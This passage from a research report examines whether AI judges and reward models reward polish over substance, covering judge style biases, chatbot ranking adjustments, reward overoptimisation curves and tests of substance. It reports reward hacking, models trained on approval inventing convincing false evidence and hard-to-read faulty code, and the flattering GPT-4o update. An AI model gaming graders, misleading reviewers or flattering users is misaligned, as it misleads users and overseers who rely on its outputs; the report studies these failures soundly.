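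That is a large improvement, but the detector was trained on the same kinds of rewriting that the benchmark uses, so it may do less well on unfamiliar styles. The detector also left most of the sensitivity to style, with marks moving by 0.501 points when only the style changed, compared with 0.566 before. When a stronger general-purpose model wrote the style reports instead, the conflict score rose to 0.853, but marks moved by 0.999 points when only the style changed. The judges were probably marking down ornate writing whether or not the idea was good.

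Restyling had a larger effect when more ideas went forward. It changed 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top 30. Some of those changes may be legitimate, since people who checked a sample of the style-only rewrites thought only about 93% of them kept the original substance.

### Where people and model judges differ

These studies mostly treat people as the standard, which is reasonable only if people are less swayed by polish. They do seem to be less swayed by formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for people.

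The human figure comes from only two people, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik estimates a margin of error of 13 percentage points, which still leaves a clear gap between the people and most of the judges. The preference may have a sensible origin, because in the full set of questions it was strongest for technical and factual topics, where headings and lists often help, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no preference.

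An AI judge's stylistic preferences affect a reward model more than a person's do because the judge applies them more consistently. If some human raters like headings and others don't, their votes largely cancel out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to votes that favour markdown 57% of the time would score it 0.28 points higher than prose. If the votes favoured markdown 97% of the time, the gap would be 3.5 points, enough to outweigh a considerable difference in content.

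A judge that likes a surface feature can still respond to content. Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose a padded answer over a shorter one that made the same points, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. But all five judges chose a complete answer over one cut off partway at least 88% of the time. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for markdown but didn't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so the models are now old.

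With more recent models and longer documents, people can be the ones who favour presentation. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where users submit a data set and a question, receive reports from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The researchers gave 500 of these comparisons to three model judges, each of which agreed with the users' votes 66% to 67% of the time. The users and the model judges tended to favour different features.

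| Feature of the report | Users chose the report with more | Model judges chose it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Tool calls while working | 60.6% | 67.9% |

Graders who favor charts and graders who favor more tool calls may both have good reasons. A good chart can show a result faster than a paragraph, and a model that makes more tool calls may have checked its work more carefully. But a model can also add uninformative charts or run checks that test nothing, so both groups are relying partly on proxies for quality.

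Sun and colleagues also found 37 comparisons in which the model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, depending on the judge, while the users chose it in 15 of the 37 (40.5%). However, the judges' own assessments determined which report counted as more correct, so their votes would tend to match. An independent statistician might have sided with the users in some cases.

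One disagreement suggests that the judges sometimes had good reasons for their choice. In an analysis of survival times, the user chose the report with the stronger charts. Two of the judges said they favoured the other report partly because it distinguished a non-significant result from evidence of no difference. That distinction affects what a reader should conclude, and it is easy to miss when looking mainly at the charts.

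In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why judges disagree with one another. They gave 21 model judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. In an analysis of 19 of the judges, two judges that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. They disagreed largely because they weighted the qualities differently. In the earlier model of choosing among drafts, this is a difference in k, the weight on surface appeal.

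The average obscures weak agreement on substance. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's assessments of the separate qualities and learned new weights from examples with known preferences. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting can help a judge that detects an unsupported claim but gives too much weight to tone, though not one that misses the claim. The new weights also reflect the preferences in the examples, which varied between data sets. Wordier answers tended to win in one and lose in another.

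### Adjusting public rankings for style

Public rankings of chatbots face the same problem as reward models, because they also rest on which answer people prefer. On LMArena, the best-known ranking site, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the votes into a strength for each model. To adjust for style, a ranking can add terms for the differences between the two answers:

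P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in length + δ × difference in formatting)

The fit estimates γ and δ together with the strengths. It can separate them from the strengths because the same two models are compared on many questions, and the difference in length between their answers varies from one question to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the formula attributes that part of A's success to length.

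Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, an unadjusted lead of 0.41 in strength. A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and the fitted effect of that extra length is 0.3. A's adjusted lead is then 0.11, so it would be expected to win about 53% of votes if the two models' answers were equally long. On the scale most chatbot rankings use, the lead shrinks from about 70 points to 18.

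In DSArena, the report with more words won 68.3% of the time, but word count no longer had a clear effect after Sun and colleagues adjusted for which models were competing and for eight other features. The number of figures still had an effect after this adjustment. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68.

The adjustment can overcorrect. Longer answers often contain more, so a visitor who votes for the extra content also raises the estimated effect of length. A model that writes long answers because it has more to say will then lose some of the credit it deserves. The adjustment can also undercorrect, because it covers only the features that someone thought to count.

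Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 publicly tested this kind of adjustment. A launch announcement that Willison reproduced gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version had reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not the one people could download.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. It described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement also reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta denied cheating and, as Shapiro reports, described its entry as normal experimentation. The public version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark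 rankings* put it below several older models, including GPT-4o, and cited a user's post placing it 32nd.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, adjusting for style moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain a small part of the gap between the two versions. The experimental one may have been better at conversation in ways that deserved votes, and it may also have had appealing habits that the adjustment missed. A comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that nearly all its answers began by praising the user's question. That is only one reader's impression, but adjusting for length or bullet points would hardly correct for that kind of flattery.

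Neither chat ranking was a good guide to the public model's ability on other tasks. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranks the public version 15th on the group's capability index among the 101 models tracked at its release.

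## Whether stronger optimisation lowers substance

If graders favour polish, training a model harder on their scores might reduce the substance of its text. It might also improve the text, but more slowly than the scores rise. Both happened in Gans's three-answer example, where quality rose at first and then fell. To find out which happens in real models, researchers need a measure of quality that the training doesn't use.

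### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known study of this question, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model built for InstructGPT. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, much as developers train reward models on people's choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, treating its score as the true quality.

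The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

To describe the curves, they measured how far each optimised model had moved from its starting point. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. The gain in gold score was then close to

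best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and b how strongly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Both numbers depend on the method and on the proxy.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b). The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

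d = e^(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b × e^(a/b − 1). Here the gain disappears about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of drafts, since KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL of 4, or about 150 drafts. Losing the whole gain would take a KL of 16, or about 24 million drafts. Best-of-n gets worse very slowly after its peak because each doubling of the drafts adds about 0.7 to the KL. Reinforcement learning can move much further, since each update starts from the model the last one produced.

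Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. In other experiments with the same set-up, they had seen models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

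Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The formula also suggests a remedy. Suppose developers pause to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, so that they cover the distance d in k equal stages. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

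k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

which is b × d × log k more than they would get in one stage. New comparisons help because they cover the kinds of answer that the model has started to write.

But the gold grader is a model trained on human ratings, so the experiment measures only how badly the proxy imitates the rater, not the rater's own errors. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Substance could therefore peak earlier than the gold score, or never rise.

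### Curves without a peak

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts were the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, so long answers can't have been the only cause.

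Quality doesn't always rise to a peak and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns that best-of-n can follow as the number of drafts, n, grows. Quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The pattern depends on how quality varies along the proxy's ranking. If higher-ranked answers are better throughout the ranking, more drafts always help. If quality drops only among the very top answers, average quality rises and then falls, as it did with Gans's answer C. In one of the paper's tests, the proxy was deliberately made wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 drafts on, a less greedy selection rule beat plain best-of-n by 10%.

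Khalaf and colleagues also present a proof that, under any measure of quality, the average quality of the answer best-of-n selects can change direction only once as the number of drafts grows, but this claim is too broad. If an answer at position u in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, has quality u − 1.46u⁵ + 1.29u³⁰, the selected answer's average quality is 0.30 with one draft, 0.33 with two, 0.26 with ten and 0.36 with 30. The claim holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. It is useful in that case because a developer can carefully grade a sample of answers, find the number of drafts at which average quality peaks, and stop there.

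Kwa and colleagues described another case without a peak, in which the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The selection rule also matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that also stays close to what the starting model would write. With this rule, adding drafts provably never reduces how often the chosen answer wins comparisons. Like the KL penalty, the rule protects against rare flaws such as the one in answer C, but not against common ones such as vagueness.

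The newest of these studies asks how far developers can safely go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of the problem, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger K allows a larger gain only until optimisation has used all the information in the comparisons about which answers are better.

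Because of the logarithm, adding data only slowly increases the amount of optimisation that is useful. If the term inside the logarithm grows from 1,000 to a million, the useful KL doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, and the largest possible gain rises by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this law with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. In their theory, the best achievable quality levels off and doesn't fall. Quality declines when a developer keeps optimising the score after the useful information has run out.

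### Legal answers that ran out of room

In most of these experiments, a model decides what counts as a good answer. Questions with known answers avoid that problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used yes-or-no legal questions, together with a reward that ignored substance completely. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 476 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward for each response was

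1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at three in either direction. A correct answer earned nothing.

They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answered in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
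| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Mean length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Missing answers account for the whole drop in the first row, which could be mistaken for a loss of legal knowledge. The prompt required each response to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and a response without that line counted as wrong. Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers, which is 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after.

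The answers went missing because most responses eventually hit the length limit, which cut them off before the answer line. The limit was 256 tokens, about 200 words here, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words. During training, the average response grew from 136 tokens to around 250.

In one example, the correct answer to a question about a consumer contract was yes. Before training, the model responded only "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words explaining that the rest of the contract still applies if one provision is invalid, but never answered the question. The longer response contained no citations or jargon, and its gain in reward came from length alone.

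Sahoo and Shenk call this "strategic abstention" and offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under their reward. The name overstates what the proof shows, because the reward penalises short responses whether or not they answer the question, and gives the model no reason to avoid answering as such. Adding the answer line to a long response barely changes its reward and, if there is room, raises it slightly because the response is two words longer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit could explain the whole collapse and that retesting the trained model with a higher limit would settle the matter.

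The experiment doesn't show that the model lost reasoning ability either. Its answers were only slightly better than a coin toss before training, so it had little ability to lose. After training, it answered only about 35 of the 320 questions, so the 65.7% figure has an uncertainty range of 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

The size of the collapse also depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and a missing one earns nothing. The average then falls only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model went from guessing to not answering, and both score close to zero. The trained model is still a waste of time for someone who reads 200 words to get a yes or no.

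The experiment does clearly show a score going up while the text gets less useful. Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect lawyerly writing without substance. It depended almost entirely on length, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum, and the score couldn't distinguish the few right answers from the rest. They made one training run with one set of weights, and no developer would train a commercial model on this reward. In the earlier model of choosing among drafts, this reward corresponds to a grader who gives substance no weight.

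### Wrong answers that persuade people

Human graders at least try to judge whether an answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the main task, a model answers a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this task in two experiments, one using a reward model trained on human verdicts on such arguments and the other using a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). In a third experiment, a model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

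People then judged what the models produced before and after training. The 35 people who judged the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| Setting | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
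|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. The judges didn't put in less effort after the model was trained, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests.

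Training changed the model's arguments. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable. In one case, its made-up economic statistics convinced a reader. The trained version also defended the same option throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched to the other by the end, which showed that its argument was unreliable. In programming, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, yet they often passed every test the judges thought of.

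Wen and colleagues attributed these results to "standard, innocuous practices", whereas earlier studies had deliberately built misleading models. When they rewarded only true correctness, correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the explanations stayed unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them.

### The missing story

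In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the practices were standard. They had planned to build on the study, and when they repeated the training, they noticed that the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons in the study's code for the reading task. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check whether the argument was true. The language model was given only the opening of the story, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and its answer was no for 86% to 88% of the examples. Training under these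 conditions can make a model's arguments more convincing but not more accurate.

The original paper doesn't make clear whether the task-specific reward model received the passage. A table in its appendix omits the passage from that model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. The human judges had the whole passage.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%.

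Another run kept the new model and the other changes but again left out or shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement must have come from access to the full stories.

This second run also weakens their claim that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking in the original training, where the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. With both faults back in place, accuracy no longer fell, so the older model or the other changes must matter too. The reward still rose without much gain in accuracy. They don't count that as reward hacking, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the score.

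Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and re-examined only part of the original study. They didn't repeat the human judgments, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test whether fixing this changes the result.

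So nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers are more persuasive than before. Even if they are, people could still accept fewer wrong answers overall if accuracy has improved enough. Suppose people accept 70.2% of the corrected model's wrong answers, as they did in the original study after training. With 28% of its answers wrong, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions. Before training, with 51% wrong and people accepting 46.7% of those, the figure would be about 24%.

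The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback, and they consider it a plausible risk for future models. But they argue that this study provides little evidence about how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the usual way, and that it probably exaggerates the effect.

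The original team replied to the critique in the forum thread. They said that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones even if the leading laboratories can. They had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They described the trained model as a "model organism", one that researchers build to study a fault, and stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

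The point about busy graders is reasonable, since many real ratings come from people who haven't read the source. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the answering model, and describing the setup as a model organism is hard to reconcile with the paper's distinction between its work and studies of deliberately induced faults. The human results still show that people accepted more of the wrong answers from the models the team trained, but they no longer support the idea that ordinary training usually has this effect.

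### The flattering GPT-4o update

A deployed product provides weaker evidence about causes than experiments do, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

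The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, the new reward could have done harm by reducing the weight of a better signal, even if it was useful in itself.

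Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. Its release process had no test for flattery. The user trial couldn't have served as one, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training on users' approval makes a model more flattering, their approval will tend to rise in a trial too.

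OpenAI published no measurements and had changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up reward may have been only part of the cause. A model can also praise a question and then answer it well, so the update fits the complaint that AI text is misleading better than the complaint that it is empty. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told it's a brave decision may well press thumbs-up long before they know whether the advice was good.

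### When polish replaces substance

These cases suggest a condition: surface gains replace substance when the grader can't see the right answer, or when the model can't reach it.

A grader that can't tell which answer is right can reward only presentation. This was true of the legal reward and of the reward model that wasn't given the story, and partly true of ChatGPT's users. The version of GPT-4o before the update gave more balanced answers, so the model didn't lack the ability. This flaw in the grading was enough to cause the problem.

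If the model can't reach the right answer, even a knowledgeable grader who gives a little credit for presentation will rank its drafts by presentation. When a question has only two possible answers, the model guesses right half the time, but nothing in the text it is given indicates which guess is right, so training has no pattern to strengthen.

Training improved substance a great deal when the grader could see the answer and the model could reach it. Favouring polish does limited harm as long as being right also raises the score. In the corrected reading experiment, the reward model still came from ordinary human preferences and probably still somewhat favoured confident, well-organised prose, but accuracy rose by 23 percentage points.

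A reward model trained on more comparisons can distinguish good answers from bad ones over a wider range. This is why Gao and colleagues found less decline with more data, and why the useful amount of optimisation in Aouad and colleagues' theory depends on the number of comparisons.

The evidence is stronger for the grader's part in this than for the model's. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, they changed only the reward, and correctness improved. The corrected reading experiment gave the full story to both the grader and the model, so it can't show how much it mattered for each. Giving the full story to the reward model and a truncated one to the language model, and then the reverse, would separate the two effects.

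## Whether substance can be measured directly

To find out whether training has replaced substance with polish, researchers need a measure of substance that polish can't raise. Such a measure is hard to build, partly because substance depends on the reader. A time limit for keeping cooked rice is useful to someone who doesn't know it, but not to a food inspector or to someone who asked about dry rice. Checking whether a claim is true also requires evidence from outside the text, and getting it usually takes far more work than writing the claim. A proof checker can determine whether a mathematical argument is valid, but no existing program can do the same for a strategy memo.

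### What a reader learns

One approach is to test readers before and after they read. Suppose a quiz asks how soon you should eat cooked rice and offers four answers. A reader with no idea gives each answer a probability of 25%. The gain from a text, in bits, is

gain = log₂(probability of the true answer after reading ÷ probability before)

so a text that doubles the probability of the true answer is worth one bit.

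| Text | Probability of the true answer after reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer with a time limit | 70% | +1.49 bits |
| Polished answer without one | 25% | 0 |
| Convincing wrong answer | 10% | −1.32 bits |

Dividing the bits gained by the number of words gives a measure of density. If the plain answer has 50 words, it supplies 0.03 bits per word, and padding it to 200 words cuts that to a quarter. The measure also depends on what the reader already knew. Someone who already gives the correct answer a 70% probability can gain at most 0.51 bits from any text.

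Unlike approval, this measure penalises persuasive errors. Suppose a model picks the right answer 60% of the time, and readers put some confidence in its answer and divide the rest evenly among the others. If the model's tone always leaves readers 95% sure of its answer, they lose 0.41 bits on average. If it leaves them 60% sure, they gain 0.40 bits. The average is highest when readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy, so training on this measure rewards a model for admitting doubt.

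The method requires questions with known answers and a steady supply of new readers, because each person can read about a topic for the first time only once. It also doesn't measure style or pleasure, and it gives no credit for useful information that the quiz doesn't cover. If a quiz about rice covers only time limits, an answer gets no credit for warning that reheating won't destroy the toxin, though that may be its most important sentence. A model trained on the quiz could learn to drop that warning. It could also learn to drop its reasons, because simply stating "one day" in an authoritative tone might change readers' quiz answers just as much in fewer words.

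### Asking editors to mark the faults

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people to identify what was wrong with a text. They surveyed 19 experts in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy about what makes a text slop, and sorted the replies into seven categories: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Density, relevance and factuality together come close to what this report calls substance.

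Professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some by people and some by AI. They first said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the passages that showed each fault. Three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which allowed the researchers to measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

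A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two editors who each call a random 36% of texts slop would agree 54% of the time, because 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.54. For the overall verdict, the three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so they agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

The editors agreed more about particular faults than about the overall verdict, but how much more depends on the statistic. Kappa was only 0.17 for density and 0.18 for factuality. *Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but assumes less chance agreement when most verdicts are the same. AC1 was 0.55 for density and 0.75 for factuality, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for the overall verdict.

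The two statistics together imply that a pair of editors agreed about factuality on roughly 81% of texts. The agreement expected by chance is about 77% under kappa and about 23% under AC1, which is why their results differ so much. Each editor marked factual faults in only about one text in seven, so most of the agreement was on texts where neither editor saw a problem.

The editors tended to highlight the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked in an article overlapped with passages the other marked. Two editors can apparently object to the same paragraph but disagree about whether it makes the whole article slop.

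Relevance, density and tone best predicted the overall verdict. Their coefficients in a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, were 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05, so their order means little. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. The same editors gave the verdicts and marked the faults, so some of the connection may come from their looking harder for faults in texts they had already called slop.

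Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts automatically. They report results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best set of features reached 0.68 and contained only grammatical measurements, such as how deeply clauses are nested and the number of noun phrases, which don't depend on whether a claim is true.

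Three model judges, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, were given the editors' guide and labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 34% for people. GPT-5 caught 12% of the texts that people had labelled slop. When it did label a text slop, people agreed 38% of the time, barely more than if it had picked texts at random. Its kappa with the human labels was only 0.01, but that is in the middle of the range for pairs of editors. A judge can't reliably match labels that people don't agree on, so the low agreement is weak evidence of whether the models can recognise poor text. All three models also have successors.

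The editors charged $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes per article, so one reading cost about $6 to $11. Even the answers, which averaged 55 words, took four to seven minutes each. A model trained on such markings would learn to avoid the faults an editor notices in that time, but editors would often miss an invented statistic that sounds reasonable.

### Counting habits

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a newer test, avoids the disagreement by counting features of the text. It tested 18 recent models on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social posts, up to ten times each. Its score combines excess length, repeated openings, evenly sized paragraphs and stock phrases. Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 21.1, and Mistral Large highest, at 40.6. The order of the models in between isn't reliable, since none of 500 random changes to the score's weights fully preserved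 it.

Roongta and colleagues deliberately left truth and usefulness out of their score, so a low score doesn't mean that a text has substance. The polished answer about rice would do well if it stayed within the length limit. The score also barely correlated with visitors' votes on which of two texts was sloppier, though the votes were too noisy to settle whether the two are related. Counting takes almost no work once the texts exist, but it is easy to game. The test for repeated openings compares only the first five words, so a model could pass it by starting with "Thanks" one time and "Thank you" the next.

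*Science or Slop?* (2026) looks for inconsistencies across whole research papers, including their tables and code. It pairs AI-generated papers with human-written ones on the same problem and checks whether the human paper gets the lower slop score. Using whole papers is an improvement because a false claim in the text may contradict a table. But the test rewards a score for identifying which paper a human wrote, so if the AI paper is better, a score that correctly rates it as better counts as wrong.

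### Acting on the text

Another way to judge a plan is to carry it out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts scored the ideas beforehand and the papers afterward, without knowing where the ideas came from.

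| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their early advantage. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, including on novelty, the fourth measure used at both stages. The AI ideas also ended up with lower average scores, but when each idea is counted once, that difference could be due to chance.

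Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work, but reviewers of the papers could see whether it did. Some AI proposals also included plans that a model could write in a sentence but that no one could easily carry out. Six of them called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic grading. No human proposal needed this change. One reviewer had thought a planned study with native speakers could be a major contribution. But leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result, so they explain only a small part of the drop.

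Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for proposals were, in most cases, only weakly correlated with scores for the finished projects. For AI-generated ideas, the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative. Expert reading of a proposal was therefore a poor guide to the outcome, at least for these projects, which all concerned ways of prompting models.

Each researcher received $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before the cost of computing and reviews. No developer could pay that for every answer in a training run. People also assign the final scores by reading papers, so good writing could still influence the scores. A model trained on such results might learn to propose small changes that are almost certain to work, or to compare its method with weak alternatives.

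Outcomes are easier to observe in software because a program can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes, and they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent. They reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each fix, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average.

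Some of the rejected fixes left the problem unsolved or broke other code. Others solved it but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to the code's maintainers. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the faults.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a test written for one particular fix may reject other valid fixes, although METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to do only that. Adding the maintainers' approval to the reward would help with verbose code, but it would make training more expensive and encourage faults that reviewers tend to miss.

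### Judging a plan in advance

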